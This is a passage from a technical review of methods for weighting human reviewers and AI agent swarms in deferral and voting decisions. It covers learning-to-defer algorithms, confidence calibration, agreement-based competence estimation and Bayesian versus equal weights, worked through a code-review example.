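This advantage took time to appear. After 10,000 queries, equal to ten months of the software team's work, plain averages still had lower regret than KL-PBD in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset. A less cautious variant, KL-PBD+, did better than both in all nine. The team would therefore need some caution to avoid the trap, but less than standard KL-PBD applies.

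The experiments also show why a system should learn how accuracy varies with agreement instead of assuming the two are equal. When all 20 answers to a medical exam question agreed, the larger Qwen3 model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On these questions, a rule that treated the share of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. Because KL-PBD estimates accuracy separately for each level of agreement, it need not assume that the answers are independent.

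Ignoring the queue hurt performance even more. In one test, where the experts could complete a review in only one round out of five, versions of the method that ignored waiting times had more than 200 times the regret of KL-PBD+.

These experiments used the answer key in place of human experts, and the method assumes that experts are always right, so it estimates the swarm's competence but not the person's. If the software team treated the reviewer's verdicts as the truth, it would be measuring how often the swarm agreed with the reviewer. On library updates, a swarm that is right 90% of the time and a reviewer who is right 65% of the time would agree on 62% of changes if their errors were independent. The system would therefore estimate the swarm's accuracy at 62% and send the updates to the less accurate reviewer whenever the reviewer was free. More reviews would reduce the uncertainty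 in this estimate without correcting it.

KL-PBD also assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes, so old results count as much as new ones. Suppose the team has 500 reviewed answers from agents that were right 75% of the time, and a new version is right 85% of the time. After another 100 reviews, the average accuracy across all 600 answers would be only about 77%.

### What if the expert's accuracy drifts?

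Mou and colleagues designed EDA-L2D for an expert whose accuracy changes during a session. Its main version uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past tasks from one task to the next. For each task, the network's inputs are the task's features and whether the expert was right the last time the system learned of a result. A simpler version has a separate, fixed deferral setting for each position in the session. They compared both with an ordinary deferral system that ignores time.

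In the image tests, the simulated experts' accuracy followed that of three real labellers over a session. For chest X-rays, the researchers based the expert on a study of how radiologists' reports varied over the working week, and for hate speech they made up the accuracy curves. The table compares the ordinary system with the recurrent network. The X-ray scores are the probability that the system ranks an image with a given finding above one without it, averaged over 14 findings.

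| Task and simulated expert | Ordinary system | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10), sharp collapse late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Images (CIFAR-10), brief lapse and recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Images (CIFAR-10), slow decline | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), general radiology | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), emergency department | 0.774 | 0.806 |
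| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up followed by fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The recurrent network was better in every case, but by how much depends on how strongly the experts drifted. Mou and colleagues chose the three labellers from the 18 whose accuracy fell most. In the X-ray test, realistic changes in accuracy were too small to affect the deferral decisions, so the researchers amplified them. They describe the result as a stress test, and it does not estimate what a hospital would gain.

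The researchers also replayed each labeller's 200 real answers. The recurrent network's gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to those in the simulation, although 200 answers were too few to distinguish the smallest gain from chance. Real answers are a harder test because people make more mistakes on difficult images, whereas the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time. But the accuracy curves used for training came from the same 200 answers, so the system's training already reflected roughly when each person would do badly. The replay therefore does not show how well the system would work in a new session.

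Most of the benefit came from what the recurrent network had learned in advance about when the expert would be reliable. When the researchers withheld all feedback about whether the expert had been right, the network's accuracy on images fell by at most 0.36 points and still beat the ordinary system's by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from the timetable. The researchers lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five tasks, a drop that did not occur in the network's training. During the drop, feedback added 0.2 to 0.6 points. The network's lead over the ordinary system still shrank, from 2.2 points to 0.7 for the labeller with the brief lapse.

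The network was also less reliable in sessions longer than those it had trained on. When the researchers extended sessions from 50 to 60 tasks, it sometimes did worse than the ordinary system, by up to 1.6 points. The simpler version kept using its last setting and stayed ahead in every case.

Late feedback reduced the benefit more than inaccurate or missing feedback did. For the labeller whose accuracy collapsed, immediate feedback added 0.36 points, feedback that was wrong 30% of the time added 0.27, and feedback that arrived only every ten tasks added 0.15. The software team would benefit even less, because some of its outcomes arrive weeks after the reviewer's bad afternoon.

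The team also could not train such a network on its own data. For each image labeller, Mou and colleagues used 45,000 training images and simulated new expert answers in each of 200 passes, which makes nine million answers. Even a simple timetable for the reviewer's working day would need months of checked outcomes.

EDA-L2D can also fall into the selective feedback trap, because once it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot observe when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest that it could occasionally defer just to gather feedback.

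They also describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that models fatigue directly. It assumes that the expert's accuracy first rises and then falls as workload accumulates. The system learns when to defer within a set budget for how the work is divided. This curve has few unknowns, so it should take fewer outcomes to fit than a recurrent network, but it would mispredict the accuracy of a person who tires differently.

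Modelling workload also accounts for the fatigue that deferring causes, which the EDA-L2D tests leave out. The simulated experts in those tests tire at the same rate whether the system sends them every task or none. A real reviewer tires partly because of the work the system sends, so each deferral can make the next one less worthwhile.

### Can a system correct an expert's answer?

The methods so far use the expert's answer unchanged. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) study numerical predictions, where an expert with predictable errors can still be useful. If a weather model always forecasts two degrees too high, subtracting two degrees makes its forecasts perfect.

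Their method, Response-Aware UCB, decides whether to buy an expert's answer and how it will correct the answer before seeing it. If the system's own prediction is h and the expert's answer is M, the final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h).

The correction Δ depends on how far the expert disagrees with the system. In the experiments it is a cubic polynomial, so it can remove a constant bias, scale the disagreement up or down, or treat large and small disagreements differently. The system fits one correction to each expert's own record and another to all the experts' records together. It combines the two, giving more weight to whichever has worked better for that expert. A new expert can therefore benefit from the others' records.

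This creates another version of the selective feedback trap. While the system is still learning the correction, its corrected predictions are poor, and a useful expert can seem not worth the fee. If the system stops consulting that expert, it never finishes learning the correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore calculate a limit on the total error that unfinished corrections can cause, and allow for it when judging whether an expert is worth the fee. They prove that regret grows no faster than √T × ln(T + 1). The proof assumes that the best correction for each expert follows a fixed rule and that expected errors are linear in features available to the system.

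The researchers tested the method on one synthetic dataset and three based on weather records. Its total cost, including fees, was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. The improvement seems to come mostly from correcting the experts' answers and less from better decisions about when to ask. On two of the weather datasets, the system bought an answer in every round that counted towards the result. A simpler decision rule with the same correction method did equally well on three of the four datasets.

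The experts were simulated sensors and fixed prediction models, so these results are not evidence about people. The system was also given the true outcome after every prediction, which is normal in weather forecasting but not for software changes.

The idea still applies to the reviewer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are unsafe, and a cautious reviewer flags 90 of them along with 190 safe ones. The reviewer is right 80% of the time overall, but 99% of the time when the verdict is "safe" and only 32% of the time when it is "unsafe". A team that learned this could release the changes the reviewer called safe and examine the flagged ones more closely, although it would again have to split its checked outcomes between two estimates.

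### Could one system combine these strengths?

None of the four methods meets all five requirements for a robust estimator. KL-PBD handles selectively observed and late outcomes, mistakes the agents share, and uncertainty, but it cannot track change over time or measure the person's competence. EDA-L2D tracks a person whose competence changes, but it needs a very large training set and gives no margin of error for its estimates. The method of Dang and colleagues allows for new experts and changing accuracy, but it learns slowly and does not report its uncertainty. Response-Aware UCB tracks uncertainty, but it needs data on every outcome.

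Combining their strengths is difficult because a cautious bound needs a long record, but tracking change requires discarding old results. In the earlier example of a reviewer whose competence changes by ten points a month, the best estimate averages the last 68 checked outcomes. If KL-PBD used only 68 outcomes and 90% of the answers were right, its lower bound would be about 65%. With a threshold of 75%, it would keep deferring to the reviewer indefinitely.

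Response-Aware UCB can blend its own prediction with the expert's. The other three methods act on one party's answer at a time, so they do not need an estimate of how often the reviewer and the swarm make the same mistakes, but they cannot gain from combining the two answers. The table compares the methods' assumptions.

| Method | How it learns the right answer | Feedback during operation | Change over time | Dependence between experts |
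|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Learns after every task whether the chosen answer was right | Only for the option it chose | Experts and their accuracy can change, but one fixed rule must suit every task | Not modelled |
| KL-PBD (Saketos and colleagues) | Asks experts, who are always right | Only for deferred queries, after a wait | None | Experts make no mistakes, and the system learns how reliable agreement among the model's answers is |
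| EDA-L2D (Mou and colleagues) | Trains on tasks with known answers, then relies on later checks | Only for deferred tasks, possibly late, wrong or missing | The expert's accuracy changes, but the tasks do not | Only one expert |
| Response-Aware UCB (Montreuil and colleagues) | Learns the outcome after every task | Every outcome, but only the answers it buys | Experts come and go, but the rule for correcting each one stays fixed | Not modelled |

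## Can competence be judged without knowing the right answers?

The software team checks only 100 changes a month, but it has the reviewer's and the agents' answers on all 1,000. If it could work out from those answers who was probably right, it would need far fewer checks. Researchers have tried to replace checked outcomes with each party's confidence, its results on similar tasks, its agreement with others, and assessments by other judges. All can produce useful estimates, but they rest on assumptions that are hard to test without checking some answers.

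### How far can a team trust an AI's confidence?

A judge is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. If every judge were calibrated, the team could put each stated confidence straight into the log-odds formula. The team would then have a separate weight for every change without having to sort the changes into kinds.

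In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried a simpler use of confidence. Their AI system searched the web for evidence about a sentence from a chatbot's response and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of about five human raters was right on 80.6%. Using the human verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%.

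This rule gave people the final say on 280 sentences. They were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%. That difference of about 30 sentences accounts for the whole gain. The rule worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI.

However, an AI's confidence contains no information about the person. The researchers had reference answers for every sentence, so they could see that people did better below 62%. They also chose that threshold using the same data on which they reported the result. The software team would need checked outcomes to establish the reviewer's advantage. If 15% of its changes fell below the threshold and the reviewer's lead on them was 11 points, the team would need about 300 checked low-confidence changes, assuming independent errors, which would take 20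 months to collect.

A reviewer's competence may change with practice. Jain and colleagues found that individual raters averaged 75.1% accuracy in the first round of the study and 82.7% in a later one, after practice. The same threshold still worked, but raters who improve that much should probably decide more of the cases. The study's best result was 91.3% accuracy, when raters could see the AI's search results and quotations but not its verdict. Practice may explain part of that result, because some of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds.

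Confidence helped much less across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested GPT-5-mini and human raters on 952 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deceptive behaviour. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, the raters' majority answer on 49.9%, and the best combination of the two on 69.3%. That gain is about four questions, far too few to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so the combination missed most of the possible gain.

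People also struggled with the questions on which the AI was unsure. On 122 of the questions it answered least confidently, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%. Combining the two did better on these questions than either alone when the researchers analysed individual answers, but the difference was not significant for majority votes.

On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and recalibration cannot fix this. A team can correct a consistently overconfident agent by measuring how often it is right at each level of confidence, as the researchers did with 634 questions whose answers they knew. But if right and wrong answers come with the same confidence, every level gets the same corrected figure, the agent's average accuracy.

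A correction learned on old tasks can also fail on new ones. Suppose a new product introduces a type of change for which the swarm reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. The swarm's log-odds weight would be 2.20 when it should be 0.41. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, so the team would follow the less accurate party in every disagreement. If the team sent only low-confidence changes to the reviewer, the reviewer would never see these. Either way, the team would get ten fewer right answers for every 50 changes than if it followed the reviewer, and it could not detect the loss from the swarm's confidence.

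### Giving the person whatever the machine leaves over

Some robots that share control with a person set the person's weight without estimating the person's competence at all. In the system that Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, describe, a person steers a robot arm with hand-held controllers. An AI system guesses which task the person intends and proposes its own movements. The arm then carries out a blend of the two:

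command = w × (robot's command) + (1 − w) × (person's command).

The robot's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x = 5 × (I × C − 0.4) − D.

I is the system's confidence that it has identified the right task. C is its confidence in its own movements, which it calculates by generating several movement plans and measuring how smooth and similar they are. D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two commands differ in direction. If I and C are both 0.9 and the commands agree, the robot's weight is 89% and the person's is 11%. If C falls to 0.3, the person's weight rises to 66%. A novice and an expert who give the same commands get the same weight.

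Du and colleagues tested this rule with 12 people who picked up, placed and stacked objects. With the rule, they succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 83% when they had full control, 44% when the robot ignored C, and 10% with a fixed equal split. The lead over full control is only four trials out of 48, and practice may explain some of it because participants always did the manual trials first. The 44% result is more informative, because it shows that people did much worse with a robot that didn't allow for its own limitations than they did without help.

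Similar movement plans can still be wrong, just as agents can agree on a wrong answer. A low weight for the machine is also not evidence that the person is competent, although there may be other reasons to leave control with the person whose goal the robot serves. In code review, a rule like this would favour the reviewer on library updates whenever the swarm was unsure, even when the reviewer was more likely to be wrong.

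### Do people know when they are right?

A reviewer's own confidence could supply the missing human half of the comparison with AI. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* analysed answers from 171 neuroscience experts. Each expert saw pairs of research abstracts in which one version had altered results, picked the version they thought was genuine, and rated their confidence. Three Llama 2 language models chose the version whose text they predicted better, and how much better they predicted it served as their confidence.

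The researchers combined one person and one model with the formula

ln(odds that version 1 is genuine) = b₀ + b_H × x_H + b_M × x_M.

x_H is the person's confidence, with a plus sign if they chose version 1 and a minus sign if they chose version 2. x_M is the same for the model. The method learns the b values from cases with known answers. A person's influence on a case is their general weight multiplied by their confidence in that case. Adding more models only adds more terms.

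The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of models. When the researchers gave all of a judge's answers the same confidence, adding an expert no longer helped reliably. The experts were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was low, 66.5% when it was moderate and 81.9% when it was high. The corresponding log-odds weights are 0.54, 0.69 and 1.51, so a high-confidence answer should count almost three times as much as a low-confidence one. With only 503 judgments, the difference in accuracy between low and moderate confidence could easily be due to chance.

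Confidence was less useful in the paper's other test, classifying noisy images. Adding a person again helped teams of machines, but these mixed teams did equally well whether or not the method used confidence. Machine-only teams did better without it.

These results do not show that the method can measure one reviewer's competence, because each expert judged only three pairs and all the experts shared one general weight. The method also needs some checked outcomes, though not many. For each test case, the researchers fitted the weights to the other 99 cases, about as many as the software team checks in a month. However, those 99 cases had an average of five human judgments each.

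Self-reported confidence can also tell us little about competence. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) asked people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. A small preliminary study found no significant relationship between participants' confidence and their accuracy.

A cautious team could use self-assessment only as a starting point. Abuhaimed and Sen, in *Effective Task Allocation in Ad Hoc Human-Agent Teams*, designed an agent that asks its human partner how well they expect to do on four types of task, such as identifying languages or landmarks. It updates its estimate for each type after every round:

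new estimate = (1 − s) × (old estimate) + s × (success rate in the latest round).

The step size s determines how quickly results replace the person's claim. If s is 0.3, a reviewer who claims 95% but is right 65% of the time will have an average estimate of 72% after four rounds.

In the first round, the person and the agent each do half the tasks of every type. After that, the agent assigns each type to one party and updates only that party's estimate. A person who underrates themselves and has an unlucky first round could therefore fall into the selective feedback trap and lose a type of task they are good at.

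### Can results on similar tasks fill the gap?

A reviewer who did well on similar changes will probably do well on the next one. The difficulty is that few past changes are both similar and checked, and the reviewer may not have judged those that are. Ma and colleagues avoid the second problem by predicting what the person would have answered. Their method has four steps:

1. The person judges 20 income profiles, without feedback.
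2. The system fits a set of simple decision rules to these judgments, and the person edits any rules that do not match how they think.
3. For a new profile, the system finds the ten most similar profiles with known answers and applies the person's rules to them.
4. It scores these predicted judgments against the known answers, giving more weight to closer matches.

A profile at distance d gets a weight of 2/(2 + d), and the remaining weight goes to a score of 50%. If all ten profiles are at distance 2 and the person's rules get eight of them right, the estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. The estimate therefore moves towards 50% when the archive contains nothing similar.

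In a test with 30 people, the system compared this estimate with the AI's calibrated confidence and picked whichever party seemed more likely to be right. When only one party was right, the system picked that party 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%, and 50% expected from a coin toss. The gain over that rule amounts to few cases, because each person judged only 20 test profiles. If each party was right about 70% of the time, with independent errors, exactly one would have been right on only about eight of those profiles, and the system would have picked the right party in less than one more case per person than the rule. In a further experiment with 293 people, systems that used these estimates led to more appropriate trust in the AI than showing its confidence alone.

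The person's rules predicted their actual decisions 80.7% of the time. Errors in these predictions make people look more alike than they are. Suppose the software team built an equally accurate model of its reviewer, and the model's errors were unrelated to whether the reviewer was right. A reviewer who is right on 95% of database migrations would appear to be right on 0.95 × 0.807 + 0.05 × 0.193 = 78%. On library updates, a true competence of 65% would appear as 59%. The reviewer would still look better at migrations, but by 18 points instead of 30.

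Income prediction also suits the method unusually well. Each profile had only five features, and the archive held tens of thousands of profiles with known answers. The software team would need ten years to build an archive of even 12,000 checked changes, and many of the early entries would describe software that no longer existed. Two changes that edit the same files may also pose quite different risks, and the team would have to update its model of a reviewer as that person learned or tired.

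*Learning to Collaborate* (Jie, 2025) describes a system that learns which tasks and judges are alike. It represents the strengths of each judge, whether a person or an AI model, as a list of numbers called a capability vector. A neural network takes these vectors and a description of the task, and produces a weight for each judge. The system adds up the judges' weighted scores for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. During training, it adjusts the vectors and the network to make the right answers score higher.

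The network can weight a botanist and a zoologist without solving the task itself, because it only has to recognise whether a picture shows a plant or an animal. Jie reports that the method outperformed earlier ones on image classification and sentiment analysis. But training requires labelled outcomes, and a judge who was not included in training has no learned vector, so the team would have to obtain one for each new version of its agents. The weights also show only how much each judge should count relative to the others, not how likely any of them is to be right.

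### What can agreement reveal?

Agreement between judges requires no checked outcomes at all. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their competences are p and q and their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = 4pq − 2p − 2q + 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

A judge who is right with probability p has an advantage of 2p − 1 over a coin toss, which is 0 for a judge who is right half the time and 1 for one who is always right. This identity belongs to the "one-coin" version of a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates. "One-coin" means that a judge's chance of being right is the same whichever answer is correct.

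One agreement rate cannot determine two competences, but three judges provide three rates. For the reviewer R and two agents, X and Y, multiplying the reviewer's two equations and dividing by the agents' equation cancels the agents' competences:

(2p_R − 1)² = (2a_RX − 1)(2a_RY − 1)/(2a_XY − 1).

Suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time, each of the two agents is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reviewer then agrees with each agent on 65% of changes, and the agents agree with each other on 62.5%. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.3/0.25 = 0.36, so 2p_R − 1 is 0.6 and p_R is 80%. The same calculation for either agent gives 75%. Taking the positive square root assumes the judges do better than chance.

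If the assumptions held, a month's 1,000 unchecked changes would be enough to estimate the reviewer's competence with a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is as precise as scoring the reviewer on about 265 checked outcomes.

But the formula attributes all agreement to competence. If both agents always give the same answer, it returns 65% for the reviewer and 100% for the agents, although their true competences have not changed. The table shows the estimates for cases where the agents' errors are partly dependent on each other but the reviewer's errors remain independent of theirs.

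| Correlation between the agents' errors | How often the agents agree | Estimate for the reviewer (true value 80%) | Estimate for each agent (true value 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 80% | 75% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 85% | 68% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 65% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.07 is enough to hide the reviewer's lead, and more data would not reveal it. Researchers have measured average correlations at least three times as high between different language models.

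Adding more copies of the agent would not expose the problem either. If the agents are interchangeable, the wrong estimates in each row match the agreement rate of every pair exactly, whether there are two agents or 20. Comparing the answers of three or more agents at once gives more information, but to use it the team would need a model of how the agents come to make the same mistakes.

Differences in difficulty between changes also distort the estimates, even if nobody copies. Suppose half of the changes are easy, and everyone is right on 95% of them. On the hard half, the reviewer is right 65% of the time and each agent 55%. Their overall competences are 80% and 75%, but the formula returns 83% and 82%. It overestimates all three judges and shrinks the reviewer's lead from five percentage points to about one.

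A team can reduce its reliance on these assumptions by treating the swarm's combined answer as one judge and measuring its competence separately, for example on old changes with known outcomes. Correlation among the agents then no longer matters, and the reviewer's competence follows from a single agreement rate. If the swarm is right on 90% of library updates and the reviewer agrees with it on 62%, the reviewer's advantage over chance is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3, so the reviewer's competence is 65%.

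The reviewer's errors must still be independent of the swarm's. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time, a swarm is known to be right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 35% of changes. If shared mistakes reduce disagreement to 30%, the reviewer's estimated accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. At 10% disagreement, the formula gives an impossible 130%, which would at least alert the team. Letting the reviewer see the swarm's answer first would make shared mistakes more likely, and a reviewer who simply copied the swarm would appear extremely competent.

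### Can fallible judges set the weights?

Organisations often ask someone to assess the experts instead of scoring their answers. A conference, for example, may appoint senior researchers to decide how much each reviewer's opinion of a paper should count. Abramowitz and colleagues model this as a jury with two levels. Experts vote on the answer, and judges, who can also be wrong, set the weight of each expert's vote.

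In the model, a judge estimates an expert's competence by how often the expert would agree with the judge. A judge who is right 60% of the time has an advantage over chance of 0.2, so by the identity from the previous calculation, every expert's advantage appears to be a fifth of its true size. An expert who is right 90% of the time seems to be right 58% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time seems to be right 52% of the time.

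These estimates are poor, but they put the experts in the right order. In the earlier example of five experts, the judge's weights are about 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. The best expert is now outvoted only if all four others disagree, and the group is right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under the best possible weights and 82% under equal weights. To reproduce the best rule exactly, the judge would have to be right more than 96.2% of the time.

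A judge can improve on equal weights only if the experts differ enough for the weights to change the result of some votes. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and two independent agents are each right 75% of the time, any two should outweigh the third, as they already do with equal weights. Judges are most valuable when some experts are right less than half the time, because any judge who does better than chance will give those experts negative weights. A judge who does worse than chance will reverse the sign of everyone's weights and do serious harm.

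Several judges' errors can cancel out. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that averaging the judges' weights gives the best possible rule if the geometric mean of their estimated odds for each expert equals the true odds. For example, if one judge doubles an expert's odds and another halves them, the average weight is correct. But imperfect judges who rely on agreement and do better than chance all underestimate good experts, so averaging their weights does not remove the error. In the paper's simulations, a second judge rarely helped, and adding an expert was often more useful than adding a judge.

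The software team would face this choice if a second engineer became available. Suppose the engineer is right 75% of the time, independently of the reviewer and the swarm, and that the 20 agents always give the same answer. As a judge, the engineer would agree with the reviewer on 65% of changes and with each agent on 62.5%, and would correctly rank the reviewer higher. But if the team counted each agent's vote separately, the agents would still win every disagreement, and the team would be right 75% of the time. Counting the swarm as one vote would let the reviewer prevail and raise accuracy to 80%. If the engineer voted instead of judging, and the reviewer, swarm and engineer had one vote each, the majority would be right 86% of the time. The engineer would then have to review every change, whereas a judge could stop once the ranking was clear.

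## How should a decision process use weights it cannot trust?

If the team computes log-odds weights from raw scores, a reviewer who got all five checked database migrations right receives an infinite weight. The team would then follow the reviewer on every migration, even if 20 agents all agreed on a different answer. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) warns that an ordinary expert can easily look perfect when only a few tasks have known answers. The team needs weights that account for how few of the reviewer's answers have been checked.

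### How much weight does a short record justify?

Suppose that before seeing any results, the team considers every competence p between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). A reviewer of competence p gets five answers in a row right with probability p⁵, and six with probability p⁶. Averaged over all values of p, these probabilities are 1/6 and 1/7. After five right answers, the chance that the next one is also right is therefore (1/7)/(1/6) = 6/7. The odds are 6 to 1, so the weight is ln 6 ≈ 1.79.

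For a judge who got k of m checked tasks right, the general formula is

weight = ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

The prior determines α and β, which work like counts of imaginary right and wrong answers added to the record. A uniform prior adds one of each. *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2015) proves that no other way of using the records leads to fewer mistakes on average, if the prior is correct and the judges' competences and errors are independent.

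The formula gives different weights to records with the same raw score. Four right answers out of five give a weight of 0.92, while 400 out of 500 give 1.38. The team has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If it averaged the log-odds over all values of p, a perfect record of five would get a weight of 2.28, which is too high.

For a single vote, only the average estimate of a reviewer's accuracy matters. A reviewer with five right answers out of five gets the same weight as one known to be right 86% of the time. When many votes depend on the same unknown, the uncertainty around that average also matters.

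### What if the team is unsure about all the agents at once?

Suppose a new model version has replaced all 20 agents. On a certain kind of change, they are either all 90% accurate or all 40% accurate, and the team considers the two possibilities equally likely. Given the true figure, their errors are independent. Each agent's expected accuracy is 65%, so if the team applied the formula to each agent separately, it would give a unanimous verdict log-odds of 20 × ln(0.65/0.35) = 12.4.

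The correct calculation averages over the two possibilities for the whole swarm:

odds = (0.9²⁰ + 0.4²⁰)/(0.1²⁰ + 0.6²⁰) ≈ (0.9/0.6)²⁰ ≈ 3,300.

The log-odds are 8.1. If all 20 agents are wrong, it is much more likely that they are all bad than that they made 20 unrelated mistakes. When the vote is split, the separate calculation can even pick the wrong answer.

| Agents' votes | Log-odds for the majority, treating each agent as 65% accurate | Log-odds for the majority, allowing for shared uncertainty |
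|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| 18 to 2 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 16 to 4 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| 15 to 5 | 6.2 | −0.8 |

Good agents would rarely split 15 to 5, so such a split suggests that the agents are bad and the minority is right. At 16 to 4 the majority is more likely to be right, but a reviewer who disagrees and is known to be 80% accurate has a weight of 1.39 and should overrule it.

Shared uncertainty also misleads the team about its own accuracy. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if competence estimates are right on average, so is the accuracy a team calculates from them. But the proof requires the judges' true competences to vary independently. In this example, a team that treated the agents as 65% accurate would expect a majority vote to be right 91% of the time. The vote would actually be right almost always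 with good agents and 19% of the time with bad ones, an average of 59%.

If the agents judge independently, checking one change could be almost enough to tell whether they are the good version. If 18 of the 20 were right about that change, the odds that they were the good version would be about 60,000 to 1. But if the agents always copied one another, even 20 right answers would raise those odds only to 2.25 to 1. A team that doesn't know how much its agents copy can score the swarm's combined answer as if it came from a single judge, though this ignores how the agents split.

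### What have researchers proved about estimated weights?

Berend and Kontorovich measure the strength of a group of independent judges by

Φ = sum of (pᵢ − ½) × ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

If the competences are known, the best weighted vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−Φ/2). For the reviewer and 20 independent agents, Φ is 5.9, so the bound is 5.2%, but the true error rate is about 1%.

If the judges' competences are unknown, no rule is best for every set of competences they might have. Berend and Kontorovich therefore compare several rules. One gives each judge a weight equal to their raw score minus one half. This weight never exceeds 0.5, so the software team can use it after a single checked answer. But the limit on the team's error rate is then 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

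With enough checked outcomes, using raw scores in the log-odds formula works almost as well as knowing the competences. But the proof requires more than 170,000 checked outcomes to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% for the reviewer and 20 independent agents. With a second theorem, the team can decide from its own records whether to trust the vote. If the records are too weak, it should hold back or use the bounded weights. Even with this theorem, the team would need about 40,000 checked outcomes per judge for a guarantee of around 10%.

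These worst-case figures are far higher than those in Berend and Kontorovich's simulations. In one simulation, five judges had competences of 50%, 51%, 74%, 77% and almost 100%. Log-odds weights from raw scores did worse than bounded weights at first, but became the best of the estimated weights after about 13 checked outcomes per judge. In another, the judges' competences were equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Log-odds weights from raw scores needed about 60 outcomes to overtake the bounded ones, and Bayesian weights were the best throughout, as they should be when the prior is correct. The software team would take almost three months to collect 13 outcomes for one kind of change, and a year to collect 60.

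Bounded weights can let weaker judges outvote a much better one. Suppose one judge is always right and two others are each right slightly more than 75% of the time. If the two can outvote the perfect judge, the decision is wrong whenever both of them are wrong, which happens on about one task in 16. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that this is the largest accuracy loss bounded weights can cause when the competences are known. They could not calculate the error rate of the Bayesian rule, so although that rule is the best one under its assumptions, a team that uses it has no guarantee of how accurate it is.

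### Why are equal weights so hard to beat?

A team can avoid estimating weights by giving everyone the same weight. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared equal weights with weights estimated by regression. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, with the regression weights tested on cases not used to estimate them.

| Prediction | People in the data | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression weights |
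|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression won only on the largest dataset. Dawes says it needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights. If the same rule applied to votes, the software team would need 315 to 420 checked outcomes to weight 21 judges. Collecting that many for each kind of change would take five to seven years. If the team treated the swarm as one judge, it would need only 30 to 40 for each kind of change, which would take six to eight months.

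Equal weights work well partly because moderate errors in the weights often have little effect on the result. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. But equal weighting requires knowing whether each predictor is positively or negatively related to the outcome. In a vote, this means knowing that every judge does better than chance.

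Economists have found the same pattern when they average forecasts, and call it the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites a 2004 study by Stock and Watson in which the weights that performed best often adapted little or not at all to past data. The usual explanation is that when the ideal weights are nearly equal, errors in estimating them outweigh the possible gain over equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that sudden changes in the process being forecast can also make estimated weights unreliable, which matters for a team whose agents change every few weeks.

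Highly correlated judges make the problem worse. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the best weight for the first of two unbiased forecasters:

w₁ = (1 − ρs)/(1 + s² − 2ρs),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors and s is the first forecaster's typical error divided by the second's. If they are equally good, s is 1 and each gets half the weight. Suppose a small sample makes the first look 10% more precise, so that s is 0.9. With uncorrelated errors, the first forecaster's weight rises only to 55%. With a correlation of 0.9, it rises to 100%. If s is 0.8, it rises to 140%, and the second forecaster gets a negative weight.

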